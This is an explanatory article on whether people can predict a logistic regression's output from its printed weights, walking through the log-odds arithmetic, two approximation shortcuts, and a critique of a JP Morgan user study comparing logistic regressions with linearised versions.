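# Can people simulate a simple linear model from its learned weights? Evidence from user studies

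## What does it mean to simulate a linear model from its weights?

A linear model computes its output by multiplying each input by a fixed number, called a weight, then adding up the products and a constant. A computer chooses the weights by fitting the model to past data, and anyone can then read them. Largely for that reason, many researchers and companies call linear models interpretable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains credit models of this family and cites interpretability as a reason.

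Experiments can test whether people are able to use a linear model's printed weights. In the simplest kind, a researcher gives someone the weights and an input and asks what the model will output, or how the output will change if the input changes. How hard this is depends heavily on the model and the exact question.

### Linear and logistic regression

Each input to the model is a *feature*, and the learned number that multiplies it is its *weight* (statisticians usually write *coefficient*). With features x₁, x₂ and so on, weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and a constant w₀, the *linear score* is

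z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

In linear regression the score is the output. Suppose a model prices flats, in thousands of euros, at 50 plus 3 for every square metre minus 2 for every minute's walk to the station. A flat of 60 square metres ten minutes from the station is priced at 50 + 180 − 20 = 210. One more square metre adds 3 to the price of any flat, so a person can read the effect of a one-unit change directly from the weight.

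Many practical questions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a borrower will default, and there the useful output is a probability. Researchers used to fit linear regression to such data too. The trouble, as Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, recount, is that a straight line can run below 0 or above 1, where no probability can lie, and that outliers pull it about. Logistic regression avoids the first problem by bending the line. It computes the same linear score and then passes it through the logistic function,

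p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where e is the constant 2.718…. The function traces an S-shaped curve. A score of 0 gives a probability of exactly 0.5, large positive scores give probabilities close to 1, and large negative scores give probabilities close to 0.

The score can also be computed from the probability. The *odds* of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 (three to one). The natural logarithm of the odds, called the *log-odds*, equals the linear score of a logistic regression: z = ln(p/(1 − p)). A weight is therefore the amount by which the log-odds of the outcome rise when its feature rises by one unit. This interpretation is precise, but few people think in log-odds.

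In the textbook chapter *Logistic regression*, Gelman and Hill (2007) use income on a five-point scale to predict support for George Bush among 1,179 respondents to a 1992 American election survey who preferred either Bush or Bill Clinton. The fitted score is −1.40 + 0.33 × income. For someone in the middle income category, the score is −1.40 + 0.33 × 3 = −0.41, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.40. In the top category, the score is 0.25 and the probability is about 0.56.

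Because the curve bends, equal steps in the score do not produce equal steps in probability. In Gelman and Hill's example, adding 0.4 to the score raises a probability of 50% to 60%, but it raises 90% only to 93%, and 7% only to 10%. The curve is steepest in the middle and flattens towards both ends because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

### Simulatability and how to test it

Lipton wrote his paper partly because he distrusted the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. He found that authors made this claim without defining "interpretable". One meaning he identified is *simulatability*, which requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. He conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought the disagreement could span only several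 orders of magnitude because human cognition is limited.

Lipton concluded from this that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because whether a person can follow one depends on its size. Nobody can work through a linear model with many thousands of weights in an afternoon, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow. Lipton noted that a large decision tree may need only a short path from root to leaf for any one prediction, so it can take little work to run. In a linear model, however, every weight enters every prediction unless its feature is zero.

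Simulatability also differs from what Lipton calls *decomposability*, which requires each input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A person may easily compute the output of a model with three heavily engineered features without understanding what any of it means. Weights on familiar features can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Someone could calculate either version's predictions correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

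Lipton's argument against linear models is about their size, and he offered no data from people. It gives no reason to expect that people would struggle to simulate a model with two or three weights. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives a different reason for doubt. It lists properties of an explanation that might affect how well people use it, including the number of "cognitive chunks", or basic units, and whether those units combine linearly or nonlinearly. The effects of both were left as open hypotheses. A two-weight logistic regression has very few chunks but a nonlinear final step, so it is a useful case for separating the two effects.

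Their larger complaint was that researchers trusted themselves to know interpretability when they saw it. They proposed three kinds of evidence instead. *Application-grounded* evaluation tests the explanation with the people who will use it, doing their real job, such as doctors making diagnoses. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people and relies on a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of features. *Human-grounded* evaluation falls between the two, with real people doing a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. It is cheaper than application-grounded evaluation and lets the experimenter control the difficulty.

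*Forward simulation* is one of the human-grounded tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe. The participant sees an explanation and an input and must state the model's output, regardless of the true answer. With a credit model, for instance, the participant must state the risk the model assigns to a borrower, whether or not the borrower later repaid. When the model is linear, its list of weights can serve as the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe *counterfactual simulation*, in which the participant sees an input and an output and must find a change to the input that would produce a different output.

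In most studies of weights that involve a changed input, the experimenter picks the change and the participant works out its effect. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, call this "what if" local explainability. In a *what-if task*, the participant knows the model's output for one input and must determine the output after a small change to that input. They justify both this task and forward simulation with the example of a defence attorney whose client has received a score from a risk-assessment model. The attorney may want to check the score's calculation, which is forward simulation, or to argue about how far a slightly different fact about the client would have moved the score, which is a what-if question.

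Slack and colleagues treat success on these tasks as a minimum requirement for calling a model locally interpretable (understandable at one input and its near neighbours). Success is not enough to show that the model is interpretable, since a person may pass both tasks just by following instructions.

### Four questions and the arithmetic behind them

"Predict the model" can mean at least four different requests, and a logistic regression makes some of them far easier than others.

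Users of a logistic regression often assign a class by comparing its probability with a threshold, commonly 0.5. The probability rises with the score and equals 0.5 when the score is 0, so a person can find the class by multiplying, adding and checking whether the score is above 0. They don't need to apply the logistic function. The worksheet that Slack and colleagues gave their participants included a line that applied it, but that line could not change the yes-or-no answer. Rough arithmetic is often enough. For example, if one product is about 40 and the others add up to about −3, the score is clearly positive. A different threshold changes the cut-off without adding much work. For a threshold of 0.2, the score must exceed ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, and a researcher can print that number next to the weights.

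For linear regression, the exact output is the score itself, which a person can work out with a calculator or by hand. For logistic regression, the person must then convert the score z to a probability by computing 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and few people can do the exponential in their heads. In the election example, nearly anyone can get from income category 3 to the score of −0.41, but converting that score to a probability of 0.40 takes a calculator, a table or a good memory of the logistic curve.

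**In which direction does the output move?** This question is equally easy for both models. If only one feature changes, the output moves in the direction given by the sign of its weight times the sign of the change. The output rises when a feature with a positive weight increases or one with a negative weight decreases. The starting point, the constant and the other weights don't matter. The person has to multiply and add only when several features change at once, to work out whether the output rises or falls overall.

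To calculate how much a linear regression's prediction changes when one feature changes, a person multiplies the feature's weight by the change in the feature. In logistic regression, that product gives only the change in log-odds. To convert it to a change in probability, the person also needs the logistic function and the model's original prediction.

In a what-if task the original output supplies that starting point, so nobody has to work through the full score again. Adding an amount to the log-odds is the same as multiplying the odds. If a change in one feature adds wd to the score (weight w, change d), the odds grow by the factor k = e^(wd), and the new probability is

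p′ = pk / (1 − p + pk).

The formula no longer includes the other features or their weights. It takes a few steps, and only finding k is awkward. But a person has to know the formula or be able to derive it, and nothing in the weights on the page suggests it.

What-if questions about the class fall between these cases. If the model already predicts "yes" and the change raises the output, the answer is still "yes", so the person only needs to know the direction of the change. If the change moves the output towards the threshold, the person also needs the score. A researcher who asks only for the new class therefore mixes easy items with harder ones.

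Success rates also need to be compared with random guessing. Someone who guesses at random gets half of all two-way class and direction questions right, but almost none of the questions that ask for an exact number. A 60% success rate would therefore be poor on two-way questions but remarkable on exact-number questions.

### Alice and Bob

Dervovic and colleagues, who later tested AI practitioners on small logistic regressions, use a hypothetical example to show the difference between direction and size. A logistic regression predicts the risk of some bad outcome, and its owner counts a risk of 0.5 or more as high. Alice's predicted risk is 0.10 and Bob's is 0.25, so both are low-risk. Each wants to know what would happen if one of their features increased by one unit and everything else stayed the same. The owner tells them both that the feature's weight is 1.61.

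Alice must first raise e to the power 1.61, which gives almost exactly 5, so one more unit of the feature multiplies her odds by 5. Her current odds are 0.10/0.90, or 0.111, and five times that is 0.556. To convert this to a probability, she divides 0.556 by 1.556 and gets about 0.36. Her risk has risen by about 0.26, and she is still low-risk.

Bob's odds are 0.25/0.75, or one third. Multiplying them by 5 gives odds of 1.667, which correspond to a risk of 1.667/2.667, or 0.625. His risk has risen by 0.375, nearly 1.5 times Alice's increase, and he is now high-risk.

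Both people received the same weight and considered the same change. The direction of the effect was the same for both and easy to see, but its size and the final class differed, and neither difference can be seen from the number 1.61. A third person who started at a risk of 0.90 would go to about 0.98, a rise of only 0.08. The odds are multiplied by 5 in all three cases, and textbooks commonly explain logistic weights this way. Gelman and Hill find odds somewhat difficult to understand and odds ratios even more obscure, and they prefer to translate weights into probabilities where possible.

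Any such translation has to fix a starting point or average over many. *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models*, a methods paper, defines a "predictive comparison" as the change in a model's expected output that goes with a change in one input. For a linear model without interactions (terms in which features multiply one another), the comparison is the weight. In general it varies with the inputs, and an analyst may want to summarise it with a weighted average. That average describes a population well enough, but Alice and Bob would each still need their own calculation.

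### Two shortcuts

A person without a calculator might still get close by using either of two approximations from statistics, both of which replace the curve with a straight line.

The more careful shortcut multiplies the weight by p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. That product is the slope of the curve at the starting point, the rate at which the probability begins to rise as the feature increases. It is correctly smaller near 0 and 1 than in the middle, but the shortcut treats the slope as constant when it actually changes as the feature increases. Alice starts on a shallow part of the curve and moves onto a steeper part, so the shortcut gives 1.61 × 0.09, or about 0.14, when the true rise is 0.26. For someone starting at 0.90, the curve flattens instead, and the same estimate of 0.14 is nearly double the true rise. It would also put that person's new risk at 1.04, which is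 impossible.

The cruder shortcut is Gelman and Hill's "divide by 4 rule". The curve is steepest at its middle, where p(1 − p) is 0.5 × 0.5, or one quarter, so a quarter of a positive weight is an upper bound on the change in probability from a one-unit increase. If the weight is small, it is also a fair estimate of the change near a probability of 0.5. In the election model, the rule gives 0.33/4, or about 0.08, and the actual difference between income categories 2 and 3 is 0.076. The rule requires no exponential and no starting probability, but leaving out the starting probability means that it gives the same answer for everyone.

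The following table sets both shortcuts against the exact change for a one-unit increase in the feature.

| Weight | Starting probability | Exact change | Weight × p(1 − p) | Weight ÷ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.61 | 0.10 (Alice) | 0.257 | 0.145 | 0.403 |
| 1.61 | 0.25 (Bob) | 0.375 | 0.302 | 0.403 |
| 1.61 | 0.90 | 0.078 | 0.145 | 0.403 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.050 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

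With a weight of 0.20, the careful shortcut is accurate enough for almost any purpose, whatever the person's starting risk. Dividing by 4 works for a starting risk of 0.50, but at 0.10 it gives more than twice the true rise. With a weight of 1.61, neither shortcut is reliable. Dividing by 4 comes closer than the careful method for Bob, because his risk rises through the steep middle of the curve. For Alice, it gives a new risk of 0.10 + 0.4025, or just over 0.50, which wrongly puts her in the high-risk group. Used as an upper bound, as Gelman and Hill intend, dividing by 4 correctly rules out any rise above 0.403.

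The bound is useful for catching errors, including one in the chapter that teaches it. Gelman and Hill calculate the slope of their election model at the average income of 3.1 and print it as 0.13. Their own formula gives 0.08, and a set of lecture slides, also titled *Logistic regression*, reports the same figure after redoing the calculation in code. The printed value must be wrong because the model's weight is 0.33, and the slope can never exceed a quarter of that, or 0.0825. A single misprint is not evidence about how people in general cope with logistic weights, but this one is hard to notice by intuition, since 0.13 looks about as plausible as 0.08 to anyone who has not divided by 4.

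## Can machine-learning practitioners predict how a small logistic regression will respond?

With both shortcuts, the reader treats the logistic curve as a straight line, but the model doesn't change. Dervovic, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), researchers at the American bank JP Morgan, proposed straightening the curve in the model itself, so that each weight would directly give a change in probability. In *Rethinking Log Odds*, they described the method and argued from a worked example that it made models easier to interpret. The experiments they announced there used credit data and had no human participants.

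Two years later, the group gave colleagues the weights of small logistic regressions and of their straightened versions, and asked how each model's output would change when one input changed. AIhub's *Building trust in AI* (2024), the team's plain-language account of the work, defines inherently interpretable models as ones whose behaviour people can infer by reading the parameters. The experiment tests whether a two-feature logistic regression meets that definition for people who work with models professionally. Dervovic and colleagues had found little earlier evidence on this. The closest user studies they knew of had used regression models, which don't pass their output through a logistic curve.

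### The linearised model

The researchers call their straightened version a Linearised Additive Model, or LAM. It keeps the linear score z of a logistic regression that someone has already trained, and it replaces the logistic function with three straight pieces:

- the output is 0 if z is below −α
- the output is 1/2 + z/(2α) if z lies between −α and α
- the output is 1 if z is above α

The constant α is about 2.5996 for every model. The middle piece is a straight line along which the probability rises from 0 at a score of about −2.6, through 0.5 at a score of 0, to 1 at a score of about 2.6. Each extra point of score in this range adds 1/(2 × 2.5996), or about 0.192, to the probability.

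To convert a logistic regression into a linear model without retraining, a person divides the constant and every weight by about 5.2, then adds 0.5 to the constant. The divisor is larger than the 4 in Gelman and Hill's rule because one line has to fit the shallower parts of the curve as well as the steepest. In the logistic regression, the same weight of 1.61 raised Alice's and Bob's risks by different amounts, whereas the linearised model adds 0.31 to both. The same conversion works for more flexible models that add up a separate function of each feature before applying the logistic function.

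The value 2.5996 comes from a proof by Dervovic and colleagues that, of all functions made of three joined straight pieces, theirs has the smallest squared error. They compute this error by squaring the gap between the function and the logistic curve at each score, then adding up the squares over scores from minus infinity to plus infinity.

The total error is taken over an infinite range, so the left-hand piece must be flat at 0 and the right-hand piece flat at 1. The logistic curve approaches 0 on the far left. If the left-hand piece sloped, or was flat at any other height, the gap between it and the curve would not approach zero, and the total error would be infinite. The same reasoning applies on the right, where the curve approaches 1.

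The logistic curve looks the same after a half-turn about the point where the score is 0 and the probability is 0.5, so the best line for the middle piece must pass through that point. Its steepness depends on α. If α is too small, the line is too steep and reaches 0 and 1 too soon, and if α is too large, the line is too shallow through the middle. The total error is lowest at a single value of α between these extremes. The researchers could not find an exact formula for this value, so they located it numerically.

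The line fits the curve fairly closely, with a largest gap of about 0.07 at the two corners where it meets the flat pieces. But the proof treats every possible score as equally important, and real scores cluster. If nearly all of a lender's customers have a low risk of default, a different line might fit them better.

### What the straight line costs

Dervovic and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy by comparing models with their linearised versions on 24 credit and bankruptcy datasets. Thirteen of these were slices of one large file of loans from the company Lending Club.

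The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Across the datasets, linearising lowered AUC by 0.000 for logistic regression and by 0.003 for each of two more flexible models, which split features into ranges and give each range its own weight.

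A linearised logistic regression should lose little AUC. Between its flat ends, the straight line rises wherever the curve does, so the model ranks people in the same order as the original. It can lose AUC only by giving several people the same risk of exactly 0 or exactly 1.

The figure of 0.000 is still weaker evidence than it looks. On seven of the 13 Lending Club slices, the original logistic regression had an AUC of 0.5000, meaning it ranked borrowers no better than chance, so linearising it had no predictive ability to remove. The Australian and Japanese credit datasets are a better test because the logistic regressions scored 0.926 and 0.934 on them. Linearising lowered each score by about 0.003.

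The researchers also measured calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it assigns a 30% risk of default go on to default. The researchers sorted predictions into 15 bins by predicted risk and found that linearising increased the average calibration error by roughly 0.005 and the error in the worst bin by roughly 0.03. For plain logistic regression, they could not distinguish either increase from chance.

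Dervovic and colleagues suspect that the calibration loss comes from the flat pieces, which turn any risk below about 0.07 into 0 and any risk above about 0.93 into 1. How often this happens depends on the data. In the Australian dataset, the linearised logistic regression gave 47% of people a risk of exactly 0 or 1. For one of the more flexible models, the share was above 80% on every Lending Club slice. They accept that their model may be the wrong choice where the difference between a 97% and a 99.99% risk matters. A user could instead stop the output just short of 0 and 1, or choose a larger α and accept a worse fit.

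The simple reading of the weights also doesn't hold on the flat pieces. If a borrower's score is far below −2.6, a small increase in one feature leaves the linearised risk at 0, whatever that feature's weight.

### The questionnaire

The researchers sent an online questionnaire to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm. Participation was voluntary and anonymous. Forty-six people responded, and the analysis covers the 36 who successfully completed the training questions and answered more than 35% of the test scenarios.

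Each scenario was a what-if task. Participants saw two models side by side. Model B was a logistic regression with a constant and two weights, and Model A was its linearised version. Participants also saw a value for each of the two features and each model's output for that input. The questionnaire then changed one feature by a stated amount.

For each model, participants answered two questions:

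- Does the output increase or decrease?
- Is the size of the change around 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30? (They could also answer "I don't know".)

After the last scenario, they said whether they found it easier to reason about Model A, Model B or neither.

The researchers did not tell participants that Model B was a logistic regression because they wanted to avoid expectations about how such a model behaves. They also write that they did not lead participants to believe the two models were related, but the questionnaire's introduction described the two types as related by a mathematical transformation. It also stated that both outputs always lie between 0 and 1. It estimated that the whole survey would take 15 minutes and advised participants to rely on intuition rather than spend long on calculations, although they could use a calculator.

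Participants first saw three training scenarios so that they could learn how each type of model behaves. Both training models started at an output of 0.500. When the first feature fell by one unit and then another, Model A's output fell to 0.384 and then 0.267, a drop of about 0.117 each time. Model B's output fell to 0.353 and then 0.230, drops of 0.147 and 0.123. An attentive participant could notice that only Model A moved in equal steps.

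Another training scenario showed the cut-off. Raising the second feature by one unit lowered Model A's output from 0.500 to 0.017, and raising it by another unit lowered the output only to 0.000, because the output cannot go below zero. The training questions covered only the direction of change, so participants saw examples of how much the output changed but did not practise estimating the amount.

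The six test scenarios used two new pairs of models, with three scenarios for each pair. Dervovic and colleagues balanced the scenarios between positive and negative changes and between positive and negative weights. Each subgroup of participants saw the scenarios in one of three random orders.

### The first test item for both models

The first test item printed in the questionnaire shows how different the two calculations are. Its models have these numbers:

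| | Constant | Weight of feature 1 | Weight of feature 2 | Starting output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (linearised) | 0.478 | 0.058 | 0.118 | 0.050 |
| Model B (logistic) | −0.113 | 0.301 | 0.614 | 0.088 |

Feature 1 rises from −9.438 to −5.983, an increase of 3.455, while feature 2 stays at 1. Feature 1 has a positive weight for each output, so both outputs rise.

For Model A, multiplying 0.058 by 3.455 gives a change of 0.20. The output rises from 0.05 to 0.25, well inside the sloping part of the line, so "around 0.20" is the correct answer.

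The same multiplication for Model B gives 0.301 × 3.455, or 1.04. This is the change in log-odds, because the output always lies between 0 and 1 and cannot change by more than 1. A participant who recognises this still needs several steps to find the change in probability. Raising e to the power 1.04 gives a factor of about 2.83. The starting odds are 0.088/0.912, or 0.0965, and multiplying them by 2.83 gives 0.273. Dividing 0.273 by 1.273 converts the odds to a probability of about 0.214. The output has risen by about 0.13, and the nearest option is "around 0.10".

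A participant who remembered the slope of the logistic curve could have avoided some of this work by multiplying 1.04 by 0.088 × 0.912, which gives about 0.08 and also points to 0.10. But they would first have had to recognise that the unlabelled model was a logistic regression.

Another test item uses the same two models and again raises feature 1 by 3.455, but from a different starting point. Model A starts at 0.650 and again rises by 0.20, so a participant could reuse the earlier answer. Model B starts at 0.686 and rises to about 0.861, a change of about 0.175. The nearest option is now 0.20, so the correct option has changed even though the weight and the step are the same as before.

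### Results

Participants did somewhat better on direction with the linearised model than with the logistic regression, and much better on size.

Practitioners most often answered "I don't know" when asked about the size of the change in the logistic regression. Wrong answers were the next most common, and correct answers were the least common. For the linearised model, most answers were correct, and "I don't know" was more common than a wrong answer.

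Dervovic and colleagues plot these responses as bar charts of counts and print no percentages. But if correct answers were the rarest of the three kinds of response, they made up less than a third of the responses about size for the logistic regression. This is a poor result for people who work with such models, though many of them declined to answer rather than choosing a wrong number.

"I don't know" was the second most common response even to the linearised model's size questions, which needed a single multiplication. Some participants evidently did not see that they could multiply the weight by the step, or did not trust the result.

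The researchers compared the models using a statistical test for paired answers, because each participant had answered the same scenario for both models. The test accounted for how one person's answers tend to resemble one another. The researchers counted "I don't know" as not correct.

| Task | Linearised model's advantage in success rate (95% confidence interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | 3 to 16 percentage points | 0.0024 |
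| Size | 23 to 50 percentage points | 0.0000027 |

Both p-values are very small. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the linearised model had no real advantage. The intervals are wide because only 36 people took part, but even the low end of the interval for size is a considerable advantage. The intervals are only for the difference between two success rates, so an advantage of 35 points could mean 10% against 45%, or 30% against 65%.

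The advantage on direction is small but a little puzzling. The signs of the weight and the step determine the direction, and linearising doesn't change the signs of the weights, so the arithmetic alone gives no reason for a difference. The researchers report that many respondents worked out from the training scenarios that they could go by the signs. Perhaps some trusted that rule less for Model B, whose outputs moved in uneven steps, but the researchers did not ask about this.

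When participants compared the two models at the end, the most common answer was that neither was easier. Only one person chose the logistic regression. Dervovic and colleagues report a 12-vote difference between the models, so 13 people must have chosen the linearised one. Participants who had a preference strongly favoured the linearised model (p = 0.0009), but the researchers acknowledge that the many "neither" answers weaken this finding.

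Finally, participants were asked whether they had mostly used intuition, mental calculation or a calculating device. The researchers do not report the answers, so readers cannot tell whether participants who calculated did better than those who used intuition.

### How the researchers interpret the results

Dervovic and colleagues conclude that logistic models are less interpretable than their linearised versions, as measured by performance on basic reasoning tasks. They expected only a small difference in how well people predict the direction of a change, because people can read it from the signs of the weights. They attribute the large difference in predicting its size to log-odds, which they consider inherently hard to reason with, whereas the linearised weights let people reason directly in probabilities.

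Researchers in their field often assume that an additive model that is easy to interpret when it predicts a quantity stays easy to interpret when a logistic function turns its score into a probability. Dervovic and colleagues argue that their study shows this assumption does not hold in general, and that publishing a logistic model's weights gives people a limited and misleading explanation. Their results support "limited" more firmly than "misleading". A person who answers "I don't know" has not learned enough from the weights, but only a person who confidently picks a wrong size has been misled, and wrong answers were not the most common kind.

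The researchers were also surprised that most participants did not say the linearised model was easier, even though they answered far more size questions correctly with it. They infer that participants interpreted the linearised weights correctly but were not confident that they had. In the extended version of the paper, the researchers suggest that anyone who explains a model in real use should also give people a way to check that they have understood the explanation.

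The researchers advise anyone publishing a logistic model's weights to consider linearising the model first, and to accept a small loss in performance so that people can understand it. They would next like to see people use the weights for something beyond predicting outputs. They also want to know whether linearising helps with more flexible additive models, in which each feature contributes through a curve or a series of steps, so a single weight no longer describes its effect.

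## Was the model hard to read, or was the test unfair to it?

Nobody told the practitioners that Model B was a logistic regression, or how to calculate its output from its weights. Someone could fail that test without any trouble with log-odds. The advice to linearise a model before publishing its weights, however, assumes that the practitioners failed because logistic weights are hard to read.

Dervovic and colleagues printed the full questionnaire in the extended version of their paper, so readers can check how far its design could have produced the result. There seems to be no published critique, reply or replication, though a short search could easily miss one. The first author's article on AIhub repeats the findings without mentioning that participants lacked the formula. The recalculations and most of the objections below are therefore new, and the researchers have had no chance to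 answer them.

### The missing formula

Lipton's definition of simulatability assumes that a person knows which calculations to work through. Participants in this study had both models' parameters but not their formulas.

Withholding the formula hurt the logistic regression more. Most people who see a constant and two weights will guess that the model multiplies and adds, which is correct for Model A. In the first test item, the sum is 0.478 − 0.547 + 0.118, or 0.049, and the questionnaire lists the output as 0.050. The same sum for Model B is −2.34, but the listed output is 0.088. A participant who tried this would have learned that the method works for Model A and fails for Model B, but not how to calculate Model B's output.

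Dervovic and colleagues withheld the model types to avoid priming participants, citing a paper on cognitive bias in usability testing. Their concern is reasonable, since a participant who reads "logistic regression" may expect trouble and give up early. However, this also withheld information that a reader of published weights would normally have, because weights don't fully specify a model without its formula.

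The experiment also tests a different claim from the one that motivated it. In *Rethinking Log Odds*, where Dervovic and colleagues first presented the example that became Alice and Bob, both people knew which steps to take. They argued that the steps are too laborious to reason with easily, even for a seasoned practitioner. The 2024 paper makes a softer claim, that such reasoning is hard without a significant amount of practice. Participants in the questionnaire had neither the formula nor any practice at estimating sizes, so their failure doesn't show whether either claim is true.

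The training scenarios partly answer this objection, because they showed the curve. When feature 2 rose from 0 to 1, Model B's output fell by 0.425, from 0.500 to 0.075. The same increase from 1 to 2 lowered it by only 0.068, to 0.007, so the relationship was clearly not linear. The training model also had a constant of zero and gave exactly 0.5 when both features were zero, so anyone who has worked with logistic regression might recognise it.

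The training did not state the formula, but its scenarios contained enough information to answer all six size questions. They paired several scores with their outputs: 0 with 0.500, −0.605 with 0.353, −1.21 with 0.230 and −2.51 with 0.075. In the first test item, Model B's score rises from −2.34 to −1.30. Interpolating between the training values puts the new output at about 0.22, a rise of about 0.13 from the starting output of 0.088, and the nearest option is 0.10. The same method leads to the right option in the other five items if the participant also notices that the curve is symmetrical. But a participant would have to realise that the output depends only on the score, write down the training values and build a small table from them. Few people would do that in a short online survey.

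The most common response to questions about the size of Model B's change was "I don't know". Participants who didn't know the formula should have answered this way, but those who knew it and were put off by computing the exponential would have too, so we can't tell from the responses which happened.

### The six test items recalculated

Dervovic and colleagues publish the weights, the steps and the answer options, but no answer key. The changes in the following table come from putting the questionnaire's numbers through both formulas and treating the nearest option as correct. The starting outputs of item 6 are reconstructed from its weights.

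| Item | Change in input | Linearised: start | Linearised: change | Linearised: nearest option | Logistic: start | Logistic: change | Logistic: nearest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feature 1, +3.455 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.20 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Feature 2, +1.694 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.20 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Feature 1, +3.455 | 0.650 | 0.200 | 0.20 | 0.686 | 0.175 | 0.20 |
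| 4 | Feature 1, −1.265 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.174 | 0.087 | 0.10 |
| 5 | Feature 2, −0.211 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.174 | 0.088 | 0.10 |
| 6 | Feature 1, −1.265 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.826 | 0.063 | 0.05 |

The linearised model's change matches an answer option almost exactly in every item. Odd steps such as 3.455 and 1.694 suggest that the researchers chose them to produce this match. Participants who multiplied Model A's weight by the step found their result on the list, which gave them some reassurance that the method was right. The correct calculation for Model B in item 1 gave 0.126, which was not on the list.

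The logistic questions also required more accurate estimates. The nearest option is 0.10 for estimates between 0.075 and 0.15, and 0.20 for estimates between 0.15 and 0.25. In the first three items, the linearised change is 0.05 from the nearest boundary, and the logistic change is about 0.025 from its nearest boundary. In the last three, the distances are 0.025 and about 0.0125. Somebody estimating by eye therefore had to be about twice as accurate with Model B to pick the right option.

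This would have penalised even a participant who recognised the logistic regression and knew the textbook shortcuts. Multiplying the change in score by p(1 − p) leads to the right option in the first three items, but in the last three it gives about 0.075, which is on the boundary between two options. Gelman and Hill's shortcut, dividing the change in score by 4, gives 0.26 in the first three items, which is closest to the wrong option of 0.30. In the last three it gives 0.13, which leads to the right option in two of them.

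A participant who read Model B's weights as if the model were linear would have got 1.04 in the first three items and 0.52 in the last three, but the largest option was 0.30. Participants could therefore tell from the options that this reading was wrong, which probably led some to answer "I don't know" instead of making a confident mistake. With smaller steps, the same misreading could have produced a number on the list. The study was therefore poorly suited to measuring how often logistic weights mislead people rather than leave them without an answer.

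The linearised model also had an advantage because its output in all six items stayed between 0.05 and 0.90, on the sloping part of the line, where each weight has its full effect on the output. In real data, many people may fall on the flat parts, as nearly half did in the Australian credit dataset. One training scenario showed the output stopping at zero, but no test item checked whether participants had understood this.

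None of this looks large enough to explain the main result. Narrow margins turn right answers into wrong ones, but they give people little reason to say "I don't know". On Model B, always ticking 0.10 would have got four of the six size questions right, and copying the answer just given for Model A would have got three, while the practitioners got fewer than a third right.

### Why the gap on direction matters

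The direction questions are the study's closest thing to a control, because the same sign rule answers them for both models. People scored 3 to 16 percentage points higher on these questions with Model A. If the curve and the missing arithmetic were all that made Model B harder, the scores should have been equal.

Dervovic and colleagues explain why this gap is small but not why it exists. The low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation. Something other than the arithmetic seems to have put Model B at a disadvantage, and it may also have lowered the scores on size.

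Subtracting the direction gap from the size gap gives a rough first guess at how much that could matter. The middle of the interval is about 10 points for direction and about 37 for size. If the same handicap applied to both tasks, the curve and the missing formula would have to explain about 27 points of the size gap. The handicap may have been greater on size, though, because a participant who felt uneasy about Model B could answer "I don't know" to a size question but had to choose "increase" or "decrease" on direction. Even so, the handicap would have to be far larger on size to account for the whole difference.

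A high direction score is also weak evidence that a participant understood the sign rule, because the correct answer is "increase" in all six items for both models. The first three items raise a feature with a positive weight, and the last three lower a feature with a negative weight. The researchers varied the signs of the weights and the steps, as they report, but they varied them together. A participant who ticked "increase" every time would have got full marks without looking at the weights. Someone who looked only at the weight's sign, or only at the step's, would have got half right. This flaw cannot have created the difference between the models.

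### Order, instructions and blank answers

In the printed questionnaire, the questions about Model A's direction and size come before those about Model B's in every scenario. Dervovic and colleagues shuffled the scenarios, but they do not mention swapping the order of the models. Participants may have been more tired or impatient when they reached Model B, but they had also just solved an easier version of the same problem. The correct direction was always the same for both models, so they could reuse a correct answer from Model A. The fixed order could therefore have raised scores on Model B as easily as lowered them.

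Whether people were inclined to copy depends partly on what they believed about the models. The introduction described the two types to participants as related, though "of a different flavour", yet the paper states that nobody was led to see a connection. Perhaps the researchers meant only that participants did not know each Model A had been made from the Model B beside it. Participants could still have taken the introduction as a reason to give matching answers or as a hint that the answers should differ. If some took it as a hint, that might explain part of the gap on direction.

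The advice about time was probably a bigger problem. The questionnaire has 33 questions, so the suggested 15 minutes allow about 27 seconds for each. That is enough time to multiply 0.058 by 3.455 on a calculator, but most people would need longer to identify an unlabelled logistic regression, exponentiate a number and convert odds to a probability. Participants could have taken longer, but the introduction encouraged them to use intuition.

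The instruction to use intuition is defensible because people outside an experiment often just glance at a table of weights, and a test of quick reading is a fair test of how they will do. But the paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that skilled participants are "unable to reliably reproduce the action of small LR models" from the weights, based on their failure to do so in a short survey that discouraged calculation. Participants' unreported answers about how they worked would help show whether the instruction caused this failure. If those who used a calculating device also failed on Model B, the instruction could not be the main cause.

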